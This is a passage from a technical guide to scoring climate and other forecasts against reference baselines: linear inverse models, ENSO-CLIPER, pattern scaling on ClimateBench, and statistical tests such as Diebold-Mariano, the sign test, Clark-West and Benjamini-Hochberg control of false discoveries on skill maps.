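April–June anomaly = 0.121 + 0.492 × (one-month trend in Niño 3.4) + 0.864 × (three-month trend in Niño 4)

The first is damped persistence with a small constant added. The second ignores the current temperature anomaly and uses only trends. For forecasts a year or more ahead, the recent anomaly usually had a negative weight in the equations, so warm conditions now led to a forecast of cooler conditions later.

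The next table shows the share of variance in Niño 3.4 that each method explained from its best starting month. A lead of zero seasons means a forecast for the three months that begin on the day of issue.

| Lead (seasons) | Persistence | ENSO-CLIPER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 77% | 85% |
| 2 | 50% | 64% |
| 3 | 17% | 41% |
| 4 | 6% | 36% |
| 5 | 14% | 24% |
| 6 | 21% | 24% |
| 7 | 17% | 28% |

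Knaff and Landsea fitted the equations to all their data, so they lowered their results to estimate performance in new years. If an equation with M predictors explained a share A of the variance in N years, the estimate for new years is

A − 2 × (M/N)(1 − A)/(1 − M/N)

With three predictors and 43 years of data, the correction lowers 40% to 31%. It is probably too small, because it counts only the predictors in the final equation and not all 14 that were tried. An analyst who wants to use ENSO-CLIPER as a reference should run it on the model's test dates instead of relying on these percentages.

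### The linear inverse model

ENSO-CLIPER forecasts a few regional indices, which is not enough for a skill map. A linear inverse model (LIM) forecasts the whole field at once:

x(t + k) = G_k x(t)

The vector x(t) contains the current anomalies, and the matrix G_k turns them into a forecast k months ahead. With one site, the best multiplier is the covariance between the present and future anomalies divided by the variance of the present ones. The matrix with the smallest average squared error has the same form:

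G_k = C_k C_0⁻¹

C_k contains the covariances between every future anomaly and every present anomaly, and C_0 contains those among the present anomalies. For a single site with stationary weather, G_k is the lagged correlation q and the forecast is damped persistence. With more sites, the off-diagonal entries of G_k let an anomaly at one site affect the forecast for another.

For example, suppose anomalies tend to drift from a western site to an eastern one, and both sites have a variance of 1. Next month's anomaly in the east has a correlation of 0.4 with this month's anomaly there and 0.6 with this month's anomaly in the west. The correlation between the two sites in the same month is 0.2. The row of the matrix for the eastern site gives

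forecast for the east = 0.29 × (east now) + 0.54 × (west now)

The two-site forecast has an MSPE of 0.56, compared with 0.84 for damped persistence. A neural network with an MSPE of 0.60 would score 0.29 against damped persistence and −0.07 against the two-site forecast. Its apparent skill over damped persistence would come entirely from access to the western site, so a model that uses neighbouring sites should be scored against a reference that can also use them.

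A matrix for a map of 1,000 cells would have a million entries, far too many to estimate from a few decades of data. Forecasters therefore compress the map into a small number of patterns, called empirical orthogonal functions, which explain as much of the variance as possible. The vector x then contains the strength of each pattern.

In *ENSO Forecast Seasonality Using the UW-PSL Cyclostationary Linear Inverse Model*, Vimont, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a LIM that they run in real time. It uses 11 patterns of sea surface temperature and five of sea level, which reflects the heat stored below the surface. Each matrix has 256 entries. There are twelve matrices, one for each calendar month, because El Niño events grow and decay at particular times of year. A forecast from January to April multiplies three of them:

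x(April) = G_March G_February G_January x(January)

This shortcut works if what the linear model fails to predict in one month is random noise unrelated to earlier months. Each matrix comes from only 65 years of data, so Vimont and colleagues first smooth the covariances over three neighbouring months.

Compressing the data into patterns can make the LIM a weaker reference in some places. The 11 temperature patterns explain 82% of the variance over the tropical Pacific, and the LIM does not forecast the rest. In a cell where most of the variation lies outside those patterns, the LIM's forecast will be close to climatology, and damped persistence may be harder to beat. A map of skill against a LIM should therefore come with one against damped persistence.

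Adding data from earlier months can also improve a LIM's forecasts. Chapman, Cane and colleagues (2015), in *A Vector Autoregressive ENSO Prediction Model*, added sea surface temperatures from 14 earlier months to those from the current month. They chose the number of months and patterns by cross-validation on 1861–1980 and tested the result on 1981–2010. They counted an El Niño forecast as useful if its correlation was above 0.5. The added months extended useful forecasts from six months ahead to nine in the test period, but by only about one month over the earlier 120 years.

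### El Niño models scored against linear references

Linear models do well at El Niño forecasting partly because the observational record is short. Schloer, Newman and colleagues (2024), in *A Hybrid Deep-Learning Model for El Niño Southern Oscillation*, measured how much data a neural network needs to match one. They trained on up to 1,500 years of simulated climate and tested on another 200. With 50 to 100 years of training data, a seasonal LIM's year-ahead forecasts of the central Pacific had a correlation above 0.5, while the network's had a correlation below 0.4. The network matched the LIM with about 300 years of data and beat it only with more than 500.

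They also built the LIM in stages. Letting the matrix vary with the season greatly improved on the simplest version, and adding sea level improved it further. If they had compared the network with only the simplest LIM, some of its advantage would have come from using the season and sea level, which a linear model can also use.

A third model used a network to correct the LIM's errors. With 1,500 years of training data, it was significantly better than the LIM at lead times beyond six months. Maps of the difference in skill for 12-month forecasts showed the largest gains in the western Pacific, and often smaller ones where the LIM was already good. (A model that contains its own reference needs a special significance test.)

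The most direct way to test whether a more complex model forecasts better is to give it the same inputs as the simpler one. *Predictability of El Niño from Delayed Observations* (2026) replaces a ridge regression with a neural network that uses the same few past observations. The network did not systematically improve the forecasts, although they easily beat persistence.

Comparisons between published scores are much less reliable. *Long-term prediction of ENSO with physics-guided Deep Echo State Networks* (2026) reports that its network outperformed every baseline, including XRO, a seasonal model of ten climate indices that is linear except for two terms. Panahi and Bracco (2026), in *LatENSO v1.0*, then refitted both models to identical data and tested them on the same 394 forecasts from 1981–2024. Averaged over lead times of 1 to 18 months, XRO had a correlation of 0.685 and the echo state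 network 0.667. The difference is small, but the network no longer outperformed XRO.

Panahi and Bracco's own system compresses 13 ocean and atmosphere fields into 32 numbers. Adding information from those numbers to a version of XRO restricted to the tropical Pacific raised its correlation by 0.019 to 0.673, with an improvement in all four test periods. A second forecasting method based on the same 32 numbers reached 0.619. The references restricted to the same region scored between 0.631 and 0.654, and the differences were too small to distinguish the method from any of them. If persistence had been the only reference, the method would have looked very successful, because its correlation was about 0.42 higher.

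LIMs can also compete with physical models. Vimont and colleagues compared theirs with 22 models in an archive of forecasts issued since 2002. For forecasts issued from July to September for the following winter, the LIM had a lower root-mean-square error than any of the 22. At lead times under a year, its skill was similar to that of the physical models on average. For this test, they trained it only on data up to 2001 but designed it with knowledge of the later events, whereas the archived forecasts were issued in real time. US CLIVAR, a US climate research programme, reports in *Simple ocean-based model shows El Niño forecast skill* that a related LIM makes skilful forecasts up to 15 months ahead.

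Linear models suit El Niño well because monthly averages of the tropical Pacific change slowly, but they may not suit other targets. *Stochastic thermodynamics and predictability of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes* (2026) tests a linear inverse model (LIM) on the Madden-Julian Oscillation, a belt of tropical storms that travels eastward over several weeks. The LIM was generally less skilful than a physical forecasting system, except in predicting the oscillation's phase. A LIM is a weaker test on such targets, and the best available physical model may be a better reference.

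### Linear pattern scaling against climate emulators

A linear reference overturned the ranking on a popular benchmark for climate emulators. An emulator imitates a computationally demanding climate model, so its target is that model's output rather than observed weather. In *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators*, Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues (2025) found that a linear method was more accurate than deep learning for temperature, while the result for precipitation depended on the amount of noise in the data.

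The benchmark, ClimateBench, provides past and future emissions of carbon dioxide, methane, sulphur dioxide and black carbon. Emulators train on six emissions scenarios and then predict maps of the average climate in 2080–2100 under a seventh. The linear method, called pattern scaling, uses only carbon dioxide and has two steps:

global temperature = w × (cumulative carbon dioxide emissions) + b

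local value = w_cell × (global temperature) + b_cell

Pattern scaling needs only two coefficients per cell, about 28,000 in total. ClimaX, the neural network that later studies had cited as the most accurate emulator, has 108 million parameters. The table shows their errors on the maps. The last column is 1 minus the ratio of ClimaX's root-mean-square error to pattern scaling's.

| Variable | ClimaX | Pattern scaling | Skill of ClimaX against pattern scaling |
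|---|---|---|---|
| Surface temperature | 0.085 | 0.0786 | −0.08 |
| Daily temperature range | 6.69 | 8.02 | 0.17 |
| Precipitation | 2.19 | 1.87 | −0.17 |
| Heavy precipitation (90th percentile) | 2.68 | 2.25 | −0.19 |

ClimaX won only on the daily temperature range, which depends strongly on air pollution that pattern scaling leaves out. When Lütjens and colleagues also counted errors in global averages and a combined measure, ClimaX and pattern scaling each won on 6 of the 12 scores.

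The result for precipitation was surprising because local rainfall does not respond linearly to warming. Lütjens and colleagues suspected that the cause was internal variability, the natural fluctuations that would occur even if emissions never changed. The ClimateBench targets average three simulations of each scenario, which is too few to remove fluctuations that last for decades. A flexible network can fit these fluctuations as if they were effects of emissions.

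To test this, they took another climate model with 50 simulations of each scenario. They trained pattern scaling and a smaller neural network on averages of between 1 and 50 simulations, and scored both against the average of all 50. For precipitation, pattern scaling was more accurate with three simulations, the two were equally accurate with about six, and the network was more accurate with larger numbers. With all 50, the network's error was 0.0748 mm a day and pattern scaling's was 0.0785 mm a day. For temperature, pattern scaling was more accurate regardless of the number of simulations. With all 50, its error was 0.099 °C, compared with 0.135 °C for the network.

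The reason for the switch is a trade-off between two kinds of error:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

Pattern scaling assumes linear relationships, which causes a bias that more data do not remove. The network has less bias but more variance, so its predictions depend more on which simulations it trains on. Averaging more simulations reduces this variance until the network's greater flexibility becomes an advantage.

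The network's 5% advantage for precipitation is weak evidence. Lütjens and colleagues stopped its training when the error on the test data stopped improving, which favours the network, but they did not retune its settings for the new data. At least one random choice of three simulations also put the network ahead on precipitation, so the ranking on ClimateBench could have been different with other simulations.

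### Ten baselines for epidemics and 23 for rivers

Two studies have measured how much the choice of reference matters. In *Mind the Baseline* (2025), Stapper and Funk compared ten baselines on COVID-19 and influenza forecasts from hubs, which collect predictions from many research teams. Depending on the baseline, between 10% and 93% of the influenza models beat it. None of the ten baselines met all of Stapper and Funk's criteria for a good one.

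The choice of baseline also changed how the models ranked. With pooled skill, this could happen only if teams skipped different weeks or places.

These hubs collect probability forecasts and usually score them with the weighted interval score, which penalises ranges that are too wide or that miss the outcome. The percentages therefore do not apply to MSPE. Stapper and Funk also found that a baseline with well-calibrated probabilities does not necessarily forecast well. For a score based on MSPE, only the accuracy of the baseline's central forecast matters.

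Pappenberger, Ramos and colleagues (2015), in *How do I know if my forecasts are better?*, tested 23 benchmarks for the European Flood Awareness System, which forecasts river flow. They used the continuous ranked probability score, which extends absolute error to probability forecasts. The system's benchmark at the time was long-term average flow, which was very easy to beat. Pappenberger and colleagues call the resulting advantage "naïve skill".

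The most useful benchmark overall was meteorological persistency, which feeds the latest observed rainfall and temperature into the same river model that produces the real forecasts. Both forecasts include the effects of water already in the soil and rivers, so comparing them isolates the value of the weather forecast. Long-term average flow, used as a benchmark, ignores the current state of the river, so even a poor weather forecast could appear skilful against it.

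Pappenberger and colleagues found that no benchmark was best for every purpose. When they analysed the seasons separately, the most demanding benchmarks used weather observed on the same calendar date in the previous 20 years. Simpler weather-based benchmarks were particularly useful for high flows, which matter most in flood warnings.

### Keeping the comparison fair

A fair reference should have the same training data as the model unless the purpose is to measure the value of extra data. *Long-Range Distillation*, which trains a weather model on thousands of years of simulated climate, also fits its linear inverse model (LIM) to simulated data. The LIM kept improving with more training data, up to at least 1,000 years. Comparing the weather model with a LIM fitted only to observations would have mixed the benefit of the neural network with the benefit of the simulations.

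The inputs matter just as much. XRO includes indices from the Indian and Atlantic oceans, but Panahi and Bracco's system uses only tropical Pacific data. They therefore scored it against a version of XRO restricted to the Pacific, to test whether their method is better, and against the full version, to test whether a forecaster should use it.

Giving the reference an unfair advantage can be as harmful as giving one to the model. The original ClimateBench study included pattern scaling, which performed very well, but it used the true global temperature from the test data, while its competitors had only emissions. Later studies left pattern scaling out of the ranking and named deep-learning emulators as the most accurate. Testing pattern scaling with the same inputs as its competitors would have shown earlier that the deep-learning emulators were not the most accurate.

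Both forecasts also need the same cut-off date for observations. The sea-level data for Vimont and colleagues' LIM can arrive as late as the 15th of the month. If a competing model's forecast is issued on the 1st, the LIM has up to two weeks of extra information. Vimont and colleagues can issue their forecast earlier by using a sea-level product that is available sooner, which would make the comparison more even.

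Tuning is harder to equalise, because modellers usually spend far more time on their own model than on the reference. At a minimum, the analyst should choose the reference's patterns, predictors and penalties by the same procedure as the model's settings, without using the test data. Panahi and Bracco used the test forecasts to choose the weight of one part of their second method. This favours the method, although the method still did no better than the references.

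They were stricter about a later change. After the test results were known, they found that a seasonal version of the method's starting forecast would have done better at lead times of three to nine months. They decided to adopt it only if it beat the original within the training data in at least three of the four test arrangements. It did so in one, so they kept the original.

The analyst should also choose the reference before seeing any scores. Picking the easiest reference afterwards exaggerates skill, while picking the hardest one separately at each site understates it, because the lowest of several noisy errors is partly due to luck. It is better to fix a short list in advance, such as climatology, damped persistence, a linear model and the current system, and publish a score against each.

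### Strong references and useful forecasts

A useful forecast can have a low skill score against a demanding reference, and some forecasters worry that this will make it look worthless. If a model scores 0.70 against climatology and a linear model scores 0.68, the model's skill against the linear one is only 0.06. The forecast still removes 70% of climatology's squared error, so it greatly benefits a user who would otherwise rely on the long-term average. The score of 0.06 means that a much simpler forecast would have given nearly the same benefit, which matters to whoever pays for the model. Publishing both scores prevents readers from concluding that the forecast is worthless.

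A user's real alternative may also be weaker than the strongest reference. If nobody issues the linear forecast, a farmer cannot use it, so the score against climatology better indicates what the model is worth to that farmer today. The score against the linear model then indicates whether a cheaper service could meet the same need.

Comparing a forecast with a reference doesn't show whether its errors are small enough for a particular decision. Wesselkamp and colleagues note that a temperature forecast with a 2 °C margin of error is fine for most people but may be too inaccurate for protecting crops. Such a forecast could beat every reference and still not help a fruit grower. ENSO-CLIPER, however, is a "no-skill" forecast by definition, but from its best starting month it explains 64% of the variance in Niño 3.4 two seasons ahead, which could be very useful to someone planning for drought.

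## Telling skill from chance, at one site and across a map

A score of 0.06 against a linear model could easily be luck if it comes from 15 seasonal forecasts. Two equally good forecasts almost never have the same MSPE over a short test, so one of them will appear to have skill against the other. The problem grows on a map, where each of thousands of cells could show skill by chance.

### How far chance can move a score

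Suppose two forecasts have errors that are all independent draws from the same normal distribution with a mean of zero. Neither forecast is better, so the true skill is zero. Wheatcroft shows that the average skill score over N dates is nevertheless negative:

expected skill = 1 − N/(N − 2) = −2/(N − 2)

The formula is the same as for a single date with N independent sites. The next table adds the range that contains 95% of the scores, calculated from the F distribution of the ratio of the two MSPEs.

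| Number of dates | Average skill score | Range of 95% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | −0.20 | −2.28 to 0.69 |
| 15 | −0.15 | −1.86 to 0.65 |
| 30 | −0.07 | −1.07 to 0.52 |
| 100 | −0.02 | −0.48 to 0.33 |

The bias comes from dividing by a reference MSPE that is sometimes small by chance. Half of the scores are still positive, so the bias mainly affects averages of many scores. For a single score, the wide range is a much bigger problem.

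The calculation assumes that the errors are normal, independent from date to date, and independent between the two forecasts. The last assumption is the least realistic, because both forecasts are for the same weather. If their errors on the same date have a correlation of ρ, the average score becomes −2(1 − ρ²)/(N − 2). With 12 dates and a correlation of 0.8, the average is −0.07 instead of −0.20, and the range of scores is also narrower. Correlation from one date to the next has the opposite effect, because 30 correlated dates are equivalent to fewer independent ones.

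### Why separate confidence intervals mislead

A common way to compare two forecasts is to calculate a confidence interval for each one's error and check whether the intervals overlap. Another is an F-test on the ratio of the two mean squared prediction errors. Both methods treat the two sets of errors as independent, and Timothy DelSole and Michael Tippett showed in 2014 that this assumption can lead to serious mistakes.

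Suppose a model's error is 0.1 °C smaller than the reference's on each of 30 dates, while the errors of both range from 0.5 °C to 5 °C. The model is more accurate on every date, but the confidence intervals for the two mean errors will overlap almost completely, because most of their width comes from differences between easy and difficult dates. Those differences are irrelevant to the comparison because both forecasts cover the same dates.

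For normal errors of equal size, the standard error of the difference between the two mean squared prediction errors (MSPEs) is proportional to √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two forecasts' errors. If ρ is 0.9, the correct standard error is 44% of the one that assumes independence. An analyst who ignores the correlation would need about five times as many dates to detect the same improvement.

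DelSole (2018), in *Recent Developments in Forecast Quality Assessment*, warns that modellers may have missed some real improvements for this reason. One example is a map from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's fifth assessment report. It compares forecasts that start from the observed state of the climate with simulations that do not, and shows where the difference is significant under an F-test.

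### Testing the average loss differential

A paired test avoids the problem by using the loss differential, d, from each date. Subtracting one forecast's squared error from the other's largely cancels bad luck that affects both equally. The average of d is positive exactly when the skill score is positive, so testing whether the average could be zero also tests the sign of the skill.

The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the standard test in 1995. The following invented example has one forecast a month for a year.

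| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 2.6 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

1. Calculate the mean of d, which is 1.0 here. If the reference's MSPE is 4, the model's is 3 and the skill score is 0.25.
2. Calculate the variance of d, called γ_0, which is 2.03.
3. Calculate the covariance between values of d one month apart (γ_1 = 1.12) and two months apart (γ_2 = −0.21).
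4. Combine them into a long-run variance, giving less weight to longer gaps:

   σ² = γ_0 + 2 × (2/3 × γ_1 + 1/3 × γ_2) = 3.38

5. Divide the mean by its standard error:

   DM = √N × (mean of d) / σ = √12 × 1.0 / √3.38 = 1.88

The result is significant at the 5% level if DM is above 1.96 or below −1.96, so the evidence that this model is better falls just short. Without the covariances, the statistic would have been 2.43, which looks like clear evidence of skill. The covariances matter because the good months come in runs, so twelve months contain less information than twelve independent ones would.

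The analyst has to decide how many covariances to include. The errors of an ideal forecast q months ahead can be correlated over gaps of up to q − 1 months, because consecutive forecasts miss some of the same events. Diebold and Mariano therefore used the first q − 1 covariances. The errors of real forecasts can stay correlated for longer. Slides from UCAR (2014), the consortium that manages the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, describe an alternative that fits a smooth curve to the covariances.

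The threshold of 1.96 is also too low for small samples, because it leaves out the error in estimating the long-run variance. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) describes a version of the test that estimates this variance from the m slowest cycles in the data and takes its threshold from a t distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. With m = 3, the threshold rises to 2.45.

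These corrections fail if the loss differential changes very slowly. Coroneo and Iacone found that strong dependence makes a real difference harder to detect. Beyond a certain point, the test can no longer distinguish a real difference from none, and often indicates a difference between equally good forecasts.

Simple references are especially likely to cause this problem. During a year-long El Niño, climatology misses by a wide margin every month, so the loss differential stays high throughout. Coroneo and Iacone compared a simple statistical model of euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2%. The constant forecast was less accurate over short horizons, but the test could not reject equal accuracy. Showing that a model beats a poor reference can even be harder than showing that it beats one almost as good as the model. Coroneo and Iacone suggest first checking whether the loss differential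 wanders without returning to a stable average, because the test is unreliable if it does.

### Counting wins instead of averaging errors

The sign test counts how often the model comes closer to the observation than the reference does, regardless of the size of the loss differential. If the two forecasts are equally likely to be closer on any date, and the dates are independent, the count has the same distribution as the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses.

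In the example, the model won in nine months out of twelve. A fair coin gives a result at least this uneven 15% of the time, so the evidence of skill is weak. To reach the 5% level, the model would have to win at least 10 of 12 dates, 12 of 15 or 21 of 30, not counting ties.

DelSole and Tippett, in *Forecast Comparison Based on Random Walks* (2016), turn the count into a graph. The line goes up one step when the model wins and down one step when the reference wins. After N dates and K wins, its height is

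K − (N − K) = 2K − N

For a fair coin, the height stays within about ±2√N in 95% of cases. The model in the example finishes at +6, just inside the limits of ±6.9. A change in slope means that one forecast has started winning more or less often.

The limits apply to a single date that the analyst has chosen in advance. A line plotted from fair coin flips is certain to cross them eventually, so an analyst who checks every month and stops at the first crossing will find differences that do not exist.

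DelSole and Tippett tried the method on forecasts of the Niño 3.4 index about two and a half months ahead, correcting each model's bias with data from 1982–1998. In later years, every other model in the comparison was significantly better than CFSv2, a US physical model, and the difference took only a few years to appear. Researchers had already traced the problem to satellite data that entered the system in October 1998. A graph that began in 1982 showed a clear change of slope around 2000.

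One regression used only an earlier monthly value of the index as its predictor. From 1999 it was significantly better than all the physical models except two from Canada, and it also beat the average of several models. In a separate test on 2011–2014, it was significantly better than only one model. That test covered just four years, so the result may not mean that the other models had improved relative to the regression.

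The sign test is about the median of the loss differential, while the skill score depends on the mean, so a model can win on most dates and still have a higher MSPE. Suppose a model wins on ten dates out of twelve, each time with a squared error 0.2 lower, and loses on the other two with a squared error 3 higher. It is significantly better by the sign test (p = 0.04), but its MSPE is higher by 0.33. The reverse happened in the earlier five-day temperature example, where the model scored 0.76 against climatology but won on only two days.

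The sign test suits errors that are far from normal, such as those in rainfall forecasts, because one extreme date counts no more than any other. But serial correlation is still a problem. DelSole and Tippett tried several corrections and found that the conclusions depended on which one they used, so they recommend applying the test without any. They argue that a long run of wins is useful even if it comes from serial correlation, since a forecaster can favour whichever model has done better lately. That is reasonable for someone combining forecasts month by month, but such a run is weak evidence that a model is better in the long term, because two equally good models can each win for long periods.

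### Resampling blocks of dates

The block bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in the mean loss differential by resampling the data. The analyst cuts the series into blocks of consecutive dates, draws blocks at random with replacement until the new series is as long as the original, and calculates its mean. Repeating this thousands of times gives a range of means, and the middle 95% serves as a confidence interval. Drawing whole blocks preserves the correlation between neighbouring dates. The model and reference errors for each date must be drawn together to keep the benefit of pairing.

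The twelve months make four blocks of three, with totals of 7.8, −1.0, 3.8 and 1.4. There are only 256 ways to draw four of them in order, so all can be listed. The middle 95% of the means runs from 0.07 to 2.07, which just excludes zero, whereas the Diebold-Mariano test just failed to reject it. Four blocks are too few for a reliable interval. Longer series have a similar trade-off, because short blocks break up the runs of good and bad months and long blocks leave too few to draw from. Coroneo and Iacone also note evidence that the bootstrap works only if the dependence is not too strong for the length of the record.

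Wheatcroft recommends resampling the difference in accuracy rather than the skill score, because the score's bias makes the reference look superior too often. With the simple interval used here, the intervals for the difference and the score exclude zero in the same cases, because in each resample the skill score is positive exactly when the mean loss differential is positive. The analyst can therefore test the difference and publish an interval for the score.

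### When the model contains the reference

Many comparisons involve nested models, where the larger model becomes the reference when some of its coefficients are zero. For instance, a regression on the state of El Niño reduces to climatology when its slope is zero. If the extra predictors are useless, estimating their coefficients still adds noise to the forecasts and raises the larger model's expected MSPE.

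With 30 independent training years and normally distributed data, five useless predictors raise the expected MSPE by 22% over climatology from the same years. An analyst should therefore expect a score of −0.22 if the predictors are useless, and a score of zero would be mild evidence that they contain some information.

Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, a working paper that the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 2007, correct for this noise. Let e_ref be the reference's error (observation minus forecast, in this formula) and let g be the larger model's forecast minus the reference forecast. The loss differential on one date is then

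e_ref² − e_model² = 2 × e_ref × g − g²

If the extra predictors are useless, the first term averages about zero. The second term can only lower the result, and it measures the noise from the unnecessary coefficients. Clark and West add it back:

adjusted differential = e_ref² − e_model² + g²

The analyst divides the mean of the adjusted differential by its standard error, allowing for serial correlation if necessary. A ratio above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level. The test is one-sided because the alternative hypothesis is that the extra predictors help.

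Clark and West checked the correction in 48 sets of simulations in which the extra predictors were useless. A test at the 10% level should give a false positive in 10% of such cases. The adjusted test typically gave one in about 8%, while the unadjusted test gave one in less than 1%, so it would also miss many useful predictors.

The adjusted test shows whether the extra predictors would help if the analyst knew their exact coefficients, not whether the fitted model forecasts better. Suppose three extra predictors explain 5% of the variance and the model has 30 years of training data. Its expected MSPE is about 6% higher than climatology's, because estimating the three coefficients adds more error than the predictors remove. The adjusted differential still has a positive average, at about a tenth of the variance, so it will be significant over a long enough test period. A skill map based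 on the Clark-West test could therefore show significant skill at a site with a negative score.

Clark and McCracken (2009), in *Nested Forecast Model Comparisons*, developed a bootstrap for the other question, whether the two models as fitted are equally accurate. In the simplest case, with a training window of fixed length n, they are equally accurate when the k extra predictors contribute variance equal to about k/n of the error variance. With three extra predictors and 30 years of training data, this threshold is about 10%. If the training period grows during the test until it has doubled, the threshold drops by about 30%, to roughly 7%, because later forecasts use coefficients estimated from more data.

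The ordinary Diebold-Mariano test can also fail with nested models. If the extra coefficients are truly zero, the two forecasts become identical as the training data grow, so the loss differential and its variance both shrink towards zero. Their ratio then does not follow a normal distribution. Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White avoided this by keeping the training window short and fixed, so that the estimation noise never disappears. A stricter version of their test checks whether anything known in advance could predict which forecast will do better. McCracken (2020), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, found that its null hypothesis is very unlikely to hold and that the test usually has little power to detect a difference.

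A skill map is normally meant to show how accurate the fitted model is, so the analyst should test the unadjusted loss differential. The Clark-West test is useful for researchers who want to know whether a predictor is worth pursuing with more data.

### Thousands of tests on one map

A 5% test gives a false positive in one case out of twenty. On the earlier 2,229-cell grid of the Pacific, a model that was exactly as good as the reference everywhere would appear significantly better or worse in 111 cells on average.

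These cells would be clustered. Suppose neighbouring cells are so similar that the grid behaves like 30 independent regions of about 74 cells each. The average number of false positives is still 111, but they now fill whole regions. There is a 21% chance of no false positives and a 45% chance that they fill at least two regions. Wilks (2016), in *The Stippling Shows Statistically Significant Gridpoints*, warns that such patches can look like coherent physical features and tempt researchers to invent explanations for them. Wilks argues that reviewers and editors should not accept maps that ignore the problem.

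Most researchers nevertheless do not correct for the number of tests when they map significance. Schutte, Olivetti and colleagues (2026), in *The Stippled Gridpoints are Statistically Significant*, randomly sampled 50 articles cited in a chapter on extreme events in the latest full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Eighteen of them tested significance on a map, and only one of those made the correction.

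The oldest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of cells. On the Pacific grid, each cell would need a p-value below 0.00002. This makes even one false positive unlikely, but it also misses most real differences.

Ventura, Paciorek and Risbey show how much the choice of method matters in *Controlling the proportion of falsely-rejected hypotheses when conducting multiple tests* (2004). They tested for trends in winter storm activity from 1949 to 1999 in 3,024 grid cells. An uncorrected 5% test found 941 significant cells, and the Bonferroni correction found 19. A method that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of significant cells that are false positives, found 338. With that rate limited to 5%, at most about 17 of the 338 would be false positives on average.

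The false discovery rate is the expected share of significant results that are false, and it can be much higher than the significance level of the test. Suppose a model is truly better in 50 cells out of 1,000, and the test detects 60% of them. An uncorrected 5% test will find 30 real differences and, on average, 47.5 false ones among the other 950 cells, so more than 60% of the significant cells are wrong.

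### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the usual method for controlling the false discovery rate in 1995.

1. Test the loss differential in each of the m cells and record its p-value.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Choose a false discovery rate q, such as 0.05, and give the i-th p-value a limit of i × q/m.
4. Find the last p-value in the list that is at or below its limit.
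5. Declare that cell significant, along with every cell that has a smaller p-value. If no p-value meets its limit, no cell is significant.

This example has ten cells.

| Rank | p-value | Limit if q = 0.05 | Limit if q = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.047 | 0.030 | 0.06 |
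| 7 | 0.21 | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.040 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.050 | 0.10 |

With q at 0.05, the fourth p-value is the largest within its limit, so the first four cells are significant. This includes the second cell, even though its p-value exceeds its own limit. Six cells would be significant under an uncorrected 5% test, and only one under the Bonferroni correction.

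The procedure is usually stricter than its nominal level, q. If m_0 of the m cells have no true difference, it keeps the expected share of false positives at or below q × m_0/m. With q at 0.10 and real differences in half the cells, that share is at most 5%. *Trends in the extremes of environments associated with severe US thunderstorms* (2019) reports that simulations by Ventura and colleagues confirmed the q × m_0/m limit for data with realistic correlations.

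Small samples can make the limits impossible to reach. With q at 0.10, the limit for the smallest p-value on the 2,229-cell grid is 0.000045. A bootstrap needs more than 22,000 resamples to produce a p-value that small. In a sign test with 12 dates, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0005, so a cell where the model beat the baseline on every date would be significant only if at least ten other cells had the same result.

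### Correlated cells and the choice of area

The original proof of the procedure assumes independent tests, which is clearly false for neighbouring grid cells. Ventura and colleagues tried the procedure on simulated data with correlations like those in real climate records, and it still kept the rate of false discoveries below the chosen limit. A more cautious version that allows for any kind of dependence detected too few real differences to be useful. Another version, designed for correlated data, took much more computation and offered little improvement.

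Wilks also found that the procedure works well with strong spatial correlation. Schutte and colleagues report Wilks's advice to set q at about twice the level wanted for the map as a whole, so q would be 0.10 for a 5% chance of finding any significant cells on a map with no true differences. Correlation makes the procedure stricter than intended on such a map, and doubling q compensates. But if real differences are rare, the guaranteed limit on the share of significant cells that are false is then close to 10%, not 5%.

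Schutte and colleagues also point out that a cell can become significant because the analyst has changed the map's borders, since the limits depend on the other p-values on the map. In the ten-cell example with q at 0.05, four cells are significant. If the analyst cuts the map to the six cells with the smallest p-values, the last limit becomes 0.05 and all six are significant, although the data in each cell are the same.

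They found the same effect in real data when they tested for unusually cold weather after sudden warmings of the stratosphere, with q at 0.10. On a map of the northern hemisphere north of 20°N, the p-value threshold was about 0.009. On a map of northern Europe alone, where cold was widespread, it was about ten times as high. That threshold was more lenient than an uncorrected 5% test, so the correction added significant cells instead of removing them.

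The procedure limits only the share of false positives in the whole set of significant cells and guarantees nothing about any single cell, so it had not failed. Schutte and colleagues recommend choosing the area before looking at the results and publishing the p-value threshold along with q. They also suggest capping the threshold at 0.05 if necessary. Choosing the area first is especially important for skill maps, because an analyst who has seen a promising patch can easily draw a border around it.

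### Three questions about a map

Controlling the false discovery rate helps identify the cells where the model and the reference differ. An analyst may instead want to know whether the two differ anywhere, or whether one is better on average over the whole area.

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| Is there a difference in any cell? | Field significance |
| Which cells differ? | False discovery rate |
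| Does the average over the area differ? | Hering-Genton test |

The usual test of field significance, from a 1983 paper by Robert Livezey and Wilbur Chen, counts the cells that pass an uncorrected test and compares the count with what chance would produce. If the cells were independent, the count expected by chance would follow a binomial distribution. For correlated cells, the analyst can simulate the count by tossing a coin for each date, or each block of dates, to decide whether to swap the model's errors with the reference's over the whole map. Repeating this many times gives the range of counts to expect if the two forecasts were interchangeable. Swapping the whole map at once preserves the correlation between cells.

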